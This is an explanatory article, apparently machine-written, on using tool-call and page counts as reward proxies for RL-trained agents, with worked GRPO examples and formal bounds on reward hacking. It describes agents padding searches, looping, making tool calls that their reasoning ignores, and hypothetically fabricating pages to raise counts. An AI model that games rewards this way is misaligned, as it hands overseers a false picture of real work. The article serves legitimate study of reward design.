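# Tool-call counts, visited pages and other proxy metrics in reinforcement learning

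## What it means to score an agent by counting

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, writing text, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading what they return, until it gives a final answer. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Training does this by changing the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing its next output.

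Ideally, the reward would measure whether the agent did the task well. Because that is often hard to measure, developers sometimes count something easier, such as tool calls, web pages opened, sources cited or words written. A measurable quantity that stands in for success is a proxy, and a tally of activity is a count proxy. Count proxies are attractive because an agent that looks things up may well do better than one that guesses, but an agent can also make twenty searches and learn nothing from them.

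### One question, one run

Suppose a developer gives a search agent the question "Which river flows through Johannes Kepler's birthplace?" A run is one attempt at the question, from the prompt to the final answer, including every tool call and result in between. Many papers call this a "rollout" or "trajectory". The prompt contains the question and instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a typical prompt from Search-R1, an early search agent of this kind. It instructs the model to reason each time it gets new information, to put search queries and the final answer between special markers, and to search as often as it likes.

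The agent first works out that it needs Kepler's birthplace, so it makes a tool call, which is a structured request to a program. Here it sends the query "Johannes Kepler birthplace" to a search engine. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which a search returns a list of pages, each with a title, an address and a short snippet, and a separate browsing tool opens a page and returns the parts relevant to the query. The agent opens a page and reads that Kepler came from Weil der Stadt. It then searches for the town, opens a second page, reads that the town lies on the Würm, and answers "Würm". In total, it makes four tool calls, two of which open pages.

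The training program compares the answer with its answer key and gives the run a reward of 1. It changes the agent only after it has several runs on the same question to compare.

### How the reward changes the policy

A common way to make that comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper on mathematical reasoning. As the documentation page Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets it out, the program samples a group of runs on one prompt, scores each of them, and gives run *i* an "advantage":

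$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A run's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then adjusts the model to make the agent's text from runs with a positive advantage more likely and its text from runs with a negative advantage less likely. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of eight runs and left the tool results out of the update, so the model was trained only on text the agent had written.

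Here is a group of four invented runs on the Kepler question. Run A is the one above. The other three end with the Neckar, which flows through Tübingen, where Kepler studied.

| Run | Answer | Tool calls | Advantage if the reward is 1 for a right answer | Advantage if the reward is the number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Würm (right) | 4 | +1.73 | 0.00 |
| B | Neckar (wrong) | 2 | −0.58 | −0.65 |
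| C | Neckar (wrong) | 1 | −0.58 | −0.97 |
| D | Neckar (wrong) | 9 | −0.58 | +1.62 |

When the reward is for right answers, the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Run A gets a strong push upwards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards take only two values, the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, here √3, so a rare success gets a bigger push than a common one. When the reward is the number of calls, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3.08. The correct run now gets no push, and the update favours run D, which made nine calls and got the river wrong.

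GRPO also gives the whole run a single advantage. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that every round of searching in a successful run therefore gets the same credit, whether it was useful or a distraction. If run A had included a pointless fifth call, a reward for right answers would have reinforced that call along with the rest. That reinforcement would have been accidental, whereas a reward for the number of calls reinforces useless calls directly.

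### The same run, scored four ways

A run truly succeeds if it does what the designer wanted. For run A, that presumably means naming the right river based on pages that support the answer. Someone would have to read the run to be sure, and nobody will read thousands of runs.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final state of the task, and Run A scores 1. According to *KnowGPO* (2026), most systems for training search agents still rely on a right-or-wrong reward at the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues chose this kind of reward for their customer-service tasks, giving 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, because it lets the agent take any route that works and doesn't let it earn reward just for the form of its tool calls.

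Outcome rewards are still proxies. If the agent had written "River Würm", a strict comparison with the key "Würm" would have given 0, while F1, the word-overlap score that *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses as its answer reward, would have given 0.67. But an agent that guessed "Würm" without reading anything would get full marks. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general gap in rewards that check only the final answer, which cannot distinguish careful work from a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

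A process reward scores something the agent did during the run. For example, if each opened page that contains a fact the answer needs earns a point, run A scores 2. In the more formal version that Ma and colleagues use, the agent must state after each tool result whether the result helped and, if so, cite it. The step earns +1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and the cited source exists, and −1 otherwise. The program then averages these scores over the steps. Process rewards usually supplement an outcome reward. *SmartSearch* (2026), for example, merges a score for each step with the score for the answer.

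Under a count proxy, run A scores 4 for tool calls or 2 for pages opened. The page count happens to equal the process reward because both pages were useful. If the agent had instead opened two pages about planetary motion, the process reward would drop to 0 while the page count stayed at 2.

These categories overlap. A reward for the number of words in the final answer is both a count proxy and, strictly speaking, an outcome reward. Researchers also use the terms differently. Lin and colleagues list a reward for retrying searches among outcome rewards, although it depends on what the agent did before answering.

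### Why designers count anyway

Counting tool calls requires no extra data collection, because any training program has to record the run in order to learn from it, and the record includes the tool calls. Prime Intellect's *Environments* explains that verifiers, a software library for building training tasks, tallies turns and tool calls automatically. This is less work than reading the run and cheaper than paying for a second language model to judge it.

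Counts also provide a signal before the agent has ever succeeded. If all four runs on a question are wrong, all four rewards are 0, each equals the group mean, and GRPO learns nothing from the question. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions "zero-variance prompts". They seem to matter in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every run failed and relative performance. A weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) suggests that the same mechanism explains why small agents did worse with an exact-match reward than with one that gives partial credit, but it did not log the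 spread of rewards within groups, which would have tested the idea directly.

A count breaks such ties, because four failed runs rarely have the same number of calls. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bonus. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus 0.01 per tool call. In the group above, where run A is right, the bonus hardly matters, and run A still gets +1.73 while run D still gets a negative advantage. If run A had been wrong too, the rewards would be 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.09. After division by their very small standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.00, −0.65, −0.97 and +1.62, the same as if the number of calls were the entire reward. The bonus alone therefore determines the advantages on questions the agent cannot yet answer. Hugging Face's trainer lets users switch off the division, so that the size of the update depends on the raw size of the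 rewards and a small bonus has only a small effect.

Some tasks, such as "Write a report on the effects of remote work on city centres", have no single right answer to compare with. For these, Prime Intellect's *Tasksets* recommends a language model as judge, which requires an extra model call per run and introduces the judge's own mistakes. Counting the report's sources can seem like a reasonable alternative if one assumes that a good report should draw on many.

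### Reward, cost or log entry

What a count does to an agent depends on where the designer puts it.

When the count is a reward, more activity earns a higher score. Lin and colleagues list a retry reward from a system called ReZero, which rewards each further search attempt as long as the run keeps to the required format. Later attempts earn less than earlier ones. Hugging Face's documentation teaches users to write reward functions with a simpler example, a two-line function that returns the length of the agent's output, so that "in the sky." scores 4 and "blue." scores 2. Any reward of this type can encourage an agent to pad its work to raise its score.

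Some designs lower the score as the count rises, because searches take time and money. In IKEA, another system in the same survey, a correct answer earns a bonus that shrinks in proportion to the share of the search budget the agent used. With a budget of ten searches, an agent that needs two keeps 80% of the bonus and one that needs eight keeps 20%. An agent scored this way may stop searching on questions where it should search. Other designs reward tool use but penalize too much of it. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bonuses for correct runs that used a tool, often together with a penalty for overuse.

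The third option is to log the count and leave it out of the reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) plots the average number of tool calls over training to see whether the agent has started to take shortcuts. A logged count puts no optimization pressure on the policy, but people can still read too much into it. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* cites an audit of agents that use tools to inspect images, which found that many calls had little causal influence on the final answer. The pressure also returns if people act on the log. A team that saves ten versions of an agent during training and releases the one with the most citations per report has selected for citations, even though they were never part of the reward.

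In software, it is very easy to switch a count from one use to another. In the older version of verifiers that *Environments* documents, the final reward is a weighted sum of scores. A tool-call count is only logged if its weight is 0, raises the reward if its weight is positive, and lowers the reward if its weight is negative.

### Ordinary and adversarial runs

A designer who picks a count proxy usually has some runs in mind, perhaps a few hundred logs from an existing agent in which the longer searches tended to end well. The policy that produced those logs is the base policy. A run is adversarial if training, selection or instruction has pushed its policy to raise the count, and ordinary otherwise. "Adversarial" describes how the policy came about and doesn't imply an intent to cheat, so two runs with identical logs can be classified differently. Run D, for example, might be an ordinary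 run by an agent that got lost, or an adversarial run by an agent that had been rewarded for long searches.

Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour that does not serve the task the score is meant to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Ordinary training is enough to produce adversarial runs, even if the agent doesn't know that a score exists. Suppose four runs on one question are alike except that one happens to repeat a search for no reason. If the reward is the number of calls, that run gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four gets under an outcome reward. The update makes repeated searches slightly more likely, so later groups contain more of them, and soon a run needs two or three to stand out.

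*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained an agent with a reward for making the necessary tool calls and no penalty for unnecessary ones. After only 100 training steps, the agent averaged 18.33 calls on chemistry questions that needed 3.15. More elaborate scores can be exploited in similar ways. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) considers having a language model judge whether an agent repeatedly tries to fix a program and test it again, and notes that the agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times.

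The reward need not include an explicit count either. Ma and colleagues describe "tool-call hacking" in research agents rewarded only for a correct answer and a properly formatted run. The agents made well-formed calls and could get answers right, but their reasoning did not depend on what the tools returned. One check is to alter the results and see whether the answer changes. Suppose someone edited the second page in run A to put Weil der Stadt on the Nagold, and the agent still answered "Würm". It may never have used the page, or it may have had good reason to distrust a page that contradicted what it already knew.

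## How counts relate to success in ordinary runs

Suppose that in a designer's logs, ordinary runs with more tool calls ended in right answers more often. This could be because searching helps, but if the correlation has another explanation, rewarding extra calls may not produce more right answers.

### Where a correlation can come from

The activity may cause the success, as it did when run A looked up Kepler's birthplace. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, built a benchmark where this holds by design. Its 1,608 questions concern invented future events, so an agent can't answer from memory, and a language model simulates the search engine. The model returns a fact behind the question if the agent searches for that fact alone, but only vague commentary if a query combines several things. The agent therefore needs several calls to collect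 its facts, though it can also make many calls without collecting any.

Alternatively, the calls and the success may have a common cause. A careful policy might search more and also read more closely, check dates and reject weak candidates. If the answers are right because of the careful reading, adding searches to a careless policy will do little to improve its answers.

Task difficulty can also affect both the number of calls and success. It usually pushes the correlation in the negative direction, because agents make more calls on hard tasks and fail them more often. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 58.84% of the questions in BrowseComp, a well-known test of hard-to-find facts, and 10.02% of those in a harder set. Its successful runs averaged 35 tool calls on BrowseComp and 61 on the harder set. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) shows experimentally that the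 task affects the count. Adding irrelevant records to the material increased calls for information by an average of 0.33 to 1.65 across three models, although the smallest increase could have been chance. The experiment did not establish that the extra calls led to better evidence. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, uses the number of tool calls as a rough measure of difficulty.

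The outcome can also determine the count. An agent that finds the answer stops, while one that doesn't may continue until it reaches a limit. In *SWE-smith* (2025), more than half of one coding agent's failed runs ended at a limit on cost or steps. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring a task's length from a reference solution instead of the agent's own run. Success still fell as length increased for 45 of 48 combinations of model and task type, so stopping behaviour is not the only reason long runs tend to fail.

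### How the sign can flip

Here is an invented log of 400 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones.

| Tasks | Calls per run | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 100 | 80 |
| Easy | 4 | 100 | 90 |
| Hard | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Hard | 14 | 100 | 30 |

Suppose that extra calls help at each level of difficulty, so that two more calls on an easy task, or four more on a hard one, raise the success rate by ten percentage points. Across all 400 runs, however, the correlation between calls and success is about −0.54. Successful runs average 5.2 calls and failed runs 10.3. A designer who saw only the pooled figures might penalize calls, which would lower the success rate on both kinds of task.

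Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If the log held only the easy tasks, the correlation would be positive, even though the agent worked the same way.

In real coding logs, the relationship between run length and success can reverse when task difficulty is controlled for. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents and found that the failed ones were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, but it did not control for difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) were able to do so in *Beyond Resolution Rates* because they had 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when they compared agents within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and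 others failed, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This held on 263 of the 416 tasks.

The within-task comparison removes task difficulty as a confounder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of taking more steps, because the agents that solved a task were not the agents that failed it. A stronger language model might take more steps and also write better code, without the steps causing its success. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this, and one of their examples shows how little the count itself may reveal. Two agents worked on the same one-line fix in 37 and 36 actions. One made a single edit, tested it and succeeded, while the other produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

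Comparisons of agents' efficiency are also less reliable when each agent's average covers different tasks. In *SWE-smith*, one model averaged 24.9 steps on the tasks it solved and another averaged 29.1, but on the tasks that both solved, the averages were 24.8 and 25.6.

Search agents mostly show the same negative pattern when researchers pool across questions. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 300 questions about Korean topics, with at most ten searches per question. Nine of the ten searched more on the questions they got wrong. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 9.21 searches on wrong answers and 7.09 on right ones. The exception was A.X-4.0, a Korean model that averaged 1.43 searches on wrong answers and 2.38 on right ones, apparently because it tended to give up too early. It got only 16 questions right, so its averages are unreliable, but they fit the idea that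 whether a high count is a good or bad sign can depend on the policy.

### Searching more and searching well

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two search agents, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using only an outcome reward. They sorted the agents' runs on seven question-answering benchmarks by whether a run had any of three faults: no search, a repeated query, or an invalid search such as a blank query. They also recorded whether the retrieved text contained the answer (recall).

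| Agent | Recall, faulty runs | Recall, clean runs | Right answers, faulty runs | Right answers, clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 43.23% | 64.48% | 19.78% | 52.04% |
| 7 billion parameters | 37.43% | 67.92% | 17.4% | 56.90% |

These are big gaps, but they don't show that more searching is better. The faulty group includes both runs with no search, which have a count of zero, and runs with repeated queries, which raise the count. Part of the recall gap is also automatic, since an agent that never searches cannot retrieve anything. And an agent may repeat a query because the question is hard and the first attempt found nothing. The same paper contains a small hint of this. Final accuracy was 34.7% when the researchers penalized faulty searching in the first stage of their two-stage training method, compared with 36.3% without the penalty.

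In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose distinct queries per question rose to more than six over training, while its recall, the share of relevant documents it retrieved, also rose. During training, the agent reviewed its own run after answering and searched again if it judged that anything was missing. The reward depended on right answers and on whether the reviews improved them, not on the number of searches. Two comparison agents made fewer distinct queries as training went on, and their recall stayed flat.

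This is probably the best evidence here that an unrewarded count can track something useful, and it is stronger because repeated queries did not add to the total. But a common cause would produce the same result, since an agent that gets better at noticing gaps in its evidence will search more and choose better queries. Nobody tested whether the same agent would have retrieved as much with fewer queries, or whether an agent worse at noticing gaps would have gained from making six.

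An agent that searches more may find the right document and still not use it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) compared two ways of searching for scientific papers on 540 questions. With keyword search, agents made 7.5 searches per question instead of 3.6, and the share of questions they failed without the target paper ever appearing in the results fell from 61.7% to 11.9%. But the share they answered correctly rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. On 277 questions, the target appeared in the results, but the agent never tried to open it and answered wrongly. In 143 of these cases, the run ended because the agent reached its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can hold at once. Long lists of results fill that space, so some of the extra searching may have left too little room for reading.

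Fewer searches can also go with equal or better accuracy. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1 averaged 3.42 retrievals per question and got 48.6% right according to a language-model judge. R1-Searcher averaged 2.30 and got 52.9%, and R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.61 and got 55.2%. R1-Searcher and R1-Searcher++ were nearly equal on the word-overlap score F1, at 45.6 and 45.3. These results don't show that searching is harmful, since the model scored only 19.3% with no retrieval. The retrieval count for R1-Searcher++ is also not typical of an ordinary policy, because its training rewarded using few retrievals in a correct run. The training also taught the model to memorize what it retrieved, so it may have needed fewer searches.

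### Changing the count on purpose

The simplest experiment is to remove the tool. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 103 scientific research tasks with and without search. With search, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose from 19.08% to 46.46% and GPT-5.1's from 12.83% to 21.61%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's barely changed (11.06% to 11.12%). Access to search clearly caused some of the first two models' success. But the experiment compares no searches with some, and a designer who rewards tool calls usually wants to know how twenty calls compare with ten.

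In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with different limits on the number of calls to each tool.

| Set-up | Limit per tool | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 10 | 7.87 | 10.3% |
| Standard agent | 30 | 13.77 | 10.5% |
| Standard agent | 100 | 14.24 | 12.6% |
| Agent told how much budget remains | 10 | 8.48 | 12.8% |

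Raising the limit tenfold less than doubled the number of searches, because the agent usually stopped well before reaching the limit. Raising it from 10 to 30 added about six searches per question and almost no accuracy. Telling the agent its remaining budget raised accuracy as much as the tenfold increase did, with far fewer searches. These agents are weak by current standards (Lee, Yoon and colleagues cite 84.4% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark), so the exact ceiling matters less than how far the agents' searches fall short of the limit.

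Lee, Yoon and colleagues also raised the search limit from 10 to 20 for two models on a fixed set of 100 questions. One model's accuracy fell from 29% to 28% and the other's rose from 12% to 16%. With only 100 questions, these changes are too small to conclude much from. *W&D* (2026) controlled the calls more directly by fixing how many the agent made at each step. More calls per step improved accuracy when the agent had few steps, but not necessarily when it had many, which suggests diminishing returns.

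*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on ambiguous questions that they can resolve only by asking a simulated user, who holds the missing details and answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Requiring GPT-5 to ask at least eight questions before answering doubled its accuracy from 20% to 40%, though Claude Sonnet 4 gained only modestly under the same kind of rule. Without such a requirement, GPT-4o-mini asked in 73.95% of its rounds and GLM-4.5 in 0.25%, yet both got about 7% right. Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased GPT-5's questions only from 1.14 to 1.90 per task. So a count can have a large causal effect on accuracy that doesn't show up in a comparison between models, and the size of the effect depends on whether the policy asks good questions.

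### What a designer can learn from the logs

A correlation between call count and success in ordinary logs is good for prediction as long as the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same. If runs above 40 calls have nearly always failed, it is reasonable to flag the next one for review. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against relying on length alone even for this, and prefer to look at the agent's early actions. Agents that read the code before editing it solved more tasks, but this correlation across 19 agents could also reflect the strength of the underlying models.

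The correlation between call counts and success doesn't show what would happen if the same agent made more calls. How well a comparison of runs estimates that effect depends on what it holds fixed.

| Comparison | What can still mislead |
|---|---|
| One agent on many tasks | Hard tasks take more calls and fail more often |
| Many agents on one task | Better agents may make more calls, or fewer, for unrelated reasons |
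| One agent on one task, many runs | A run that happens to find the answer early also stops early |
| One agent on one task, with the count set by the experimenter | The instruction to continue may itself change the agent's behaviour |

Repeated runs by one agent on one task are easy to obtain, since every GRPO group consists of them, but to show causation the experimenter has to force the count to change. With the Kepler question, one could save a run just before the agent answers and continue it a hundred times from there. In fifty continuations the agent answers straight away, and in the other fifty it must search once more first. The difference in success rate is the effect of forcing that extra search. A third set, in which the agent must think again without searching, would help separate the effect of the search from the effect of being told to reconsider. The experiment would need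 repeating across many tasks and at different points in the run, because a second search may help much more than a twentieth.

Even then, the result applies to the searches this policy makes when it isn't rewarded for searching, and rewarding the count can change which searches it makes.

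## Why the relation fails when the count is optimised

Rewarding a count can lead an agent to produce kinds of run that are rare in the designer's logs, and the correlation in those logs provides little evidence about such runs.

| Kind of run | Share of runs | Pages opened | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 49.95% | 8 | 70% |
| Short | 49.95% | 2 | 30% |
| Loop | 0.1% | 40 | 5% |

Without the loops, half the runs are long and half are short. The page count averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and success (1 or 0) averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between them is 0.40, so a designer might well decide to reward page visits.

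A looping agent gets stuck and keeps reopening the same pages. Including these runs lowers the correlation only to about 0.37, because a correlation weights each kind of run by how often it occurs. The maximum page count doesn't depend on how often a kind of run occurs. The policy with the highest count loops every time and succeeds in 5% of runs instead of 50%.

Training can reach this policy even though loops are rare. With GRPO and groups of eight runs, about one group in 125 contains a loop. If four of the other seven runs are long and three are short, the loop gets an advantage of +2.57 and the long runs get −0.15. The update therefore makes loops more likely and long runs less likely, so loops spread the same way as the repeated searches described earlier.

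### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal account of this failure in terms of the base policy. To compare policies, they use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy *π* is in each state *s* and takes each action *a* there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(\text{at step } t,\ \pi \text{ is in } s \text{ and takes } a)$$

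The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancy measure sum to one. A policy's expected reward is then the average of the reward over its occupancy measure. For a language-model agent, the state could be the transcript so far and the action could be the next thing it writes. The page example is simpler if we treat a complete run, including its result, as a single action. The occupancy measure is then the share of each kind of run.

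A proxy is *r*-correlated if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes scores that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The definition also requires the agent to do worse than the base policy, which makes it narrower than the everyday definition of reward hacking. If the base policy succeeds 50% of the time, an agent that pads every run with useless pages but still succeeds 55% of the time is not reward hacking in this sense.

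### A bound on the true gain

How much can the proxy mislead? Let $\tilde Z$ be the proxy and $Z$ the true reward, each with its base-policy mean subtracted and divided by its base-policy standard deviation. Under the base policy both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is *r*. Now split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

$$\tilde Z = rZ + W$$

Under the base policy, the remainder $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², and it is uncorrelated with $Z$. Averaging both sides over the runs of a new policy *π* gives

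$$\text{proxy gain} = r \times \text{true gain} + \mathbb{E}_\pi[W]$$

where the gains are improvements over the base policy, in base-policy standard deviations. The danger lies in the last term. The new policy may have raised the proxy by seeking out runs with a large remainder, such as loops.

That term has a limit, which depends on how far the new policy has moved. Let $L = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$ be the ratio of the two occupancy measures, so that a run the new policy makes twice as often has $L = 2$. Because $W$ averages zero under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

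$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[W] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[W(L-1)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[W^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[(L-1)^2]} = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, is the base-policy average of $(L-1)^2$. Substituting this into the previous equation gives the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

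The theorem requires that the new policy only do things the base policy sometimes does. Otherwise $L$ would involve a division by zero, and the correlation would not limit how bad the new behaviour could be.

A weaker correlation lowers the largest gain that can be guaranteed, despite the factor 1/r. By the same inequality, the proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the guaranteed gain is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This multiplier rises with *r* and is about 0.19 for the page count, where *r* is about 0.37.

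For three policies the agent might move to, the bound gives these values:

| New policy | Success rate | χ² | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops only | 5% | 999 | −50.6 | −0.90 |
| Long runs only | 70% | 1.0 | −0.01 | +0.40 |
| 98.7% long runs, 1.3% loops | 69% | 1.1 | +0.20 | +0.38 |

The bound holds in every row, but it can be very loose. It doesn't even guarantee that moving to long runs is an improvement, because it uses only the true reward's correlation with the page count, and a different true reward with the same correlation could assign a high value to loops. For the same reason, the policy with the best guarantee produces loops thirteen times as often as the base policy. That policy still succeeds 69% of the time, and the bound guarantees about 60%.

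### Chi-squared and KL penalties

The bound leads directly to a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. KL is the average of $\log L$ under the new policy, whereas $\chi^2$ is the average of $L$ under that policy, minus one.

A policy that only loops does so 1,000 times as often as the base policy, so its χ² is 999 and its KL is about 6.9. A policy that makes only long runs makes them about twice as often as the base policy, so its χ² is about 1.0 and its KL about 0.7. Moving to loops adds about 35 pages per run, roughly twelve times the 3 or so added by moving to long runs. The KL penalty is only ten times as high for loops, so they add more pages per unit of penalty than long runs do. The $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty is 32 times as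 high for loops, so under that penalty they add fewer pages per unit.

No setting of the KL penalty handles this example well. If the agent maximises pages minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the share of each kind of run by exp(pages/β) and rescales. Almost half the runs are loops at β = 5, while the agent barely changes when β is very large. The best setting is near β = 10, where the agent succeeds about 54% of the time, compared with 69% under the χ² penalty that the theorem prescribes. The gap could be much smaller with different numbers, but a KL penalty will generally be weak against rare behaviour that scores extremely well.

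Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should compare occupancy measures rather than the choices a policy makes in each state, because small changes in those choices can add up. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

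When a chatbot writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The authors expect them to diverge for agents that use tools. For KL, whether they diverge depends partly on how a state is defined. If the state is the whole transcript, the KL terms for the individual steps add up to the KL for the whole run, because the tools' probabilities cancel out of the ratio. However, averaging over steps can hide the problem. The loop's KL of 6.9 is only 0.17 per page opening when averaged over 40 openings, compared with 0.09 for a long run.

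### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The loop is only one way a page count can fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. In some runs the agent opens eight pages because it is thorough, and in others because its first few results were useless. Excluding the loops, long runs are one standard deviation above average in pages but only 0.4 in success. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest of the four to counter, since a designer can use Bayesian reasoning to discount high scores.

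Noise alone may do little damage, depending on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If large errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The invented logs contain a crude version of this, since among runs that visited at least eight pages, those that visited more succeeded less often.

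In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the agent outside the range where the designer observed the relationship. A straight line through the short and long runs predicts that each extra page adds 6.7 percentage points of success, so a run with 40 pages should succeed 283% of the time. The true curve may flatten as the useful pages run out. It may also change sharply, for example when the opened pages fill the agent's context and push out the question. *Embedded Agency* likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

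In causal Goodhart, the designer breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal by intervening on the proxy. If care causes both long runs and success, as in the earlier example, a careless agent ordered to open eight pages may still succeed only 30% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example in which answer length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

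The theorem requires the χ² penalty to compare everything that affects the true reward. In the causal case, an agent that opens two useful pages and six random ones has the same page count as a genuine long run. If the penalty compares only page counts, it does not distinguish between the two, and the 70% success rate no longer applies.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The usual example is a story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. A search agent that can also write files might similarly create dozens of blank pages and open them. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were not expected to capture this effect, because the 2022 models were too weak to carry out such strategies. The adversarial runs defined earlier are a broader category, since a run trained towards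 a high count may fail in any of the four ways.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer might want a simplified proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. A change may still affect one and leave the other the same, so the proxy can ignore some distinctions that the true reward makes.

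If the agent could only mix short and long runs, the page count would be an unhackable proxy for success, because both would rank every mix in the same order. This no longer holds once the agent can also loop, because replacing short runs with loops raises the page count and lowers success.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current step.

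The proof is short for policies that can take their own history into account. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same value as one mixture under the first reward and as one mixture under the second. If the two mixtures had different values of λ, say 0.6 under the first reward and 0.4 under the second, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 would be worse than the policy under the first reward and better under the second, which would make the pair hackable. The two values of λ must therefore always be equal, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

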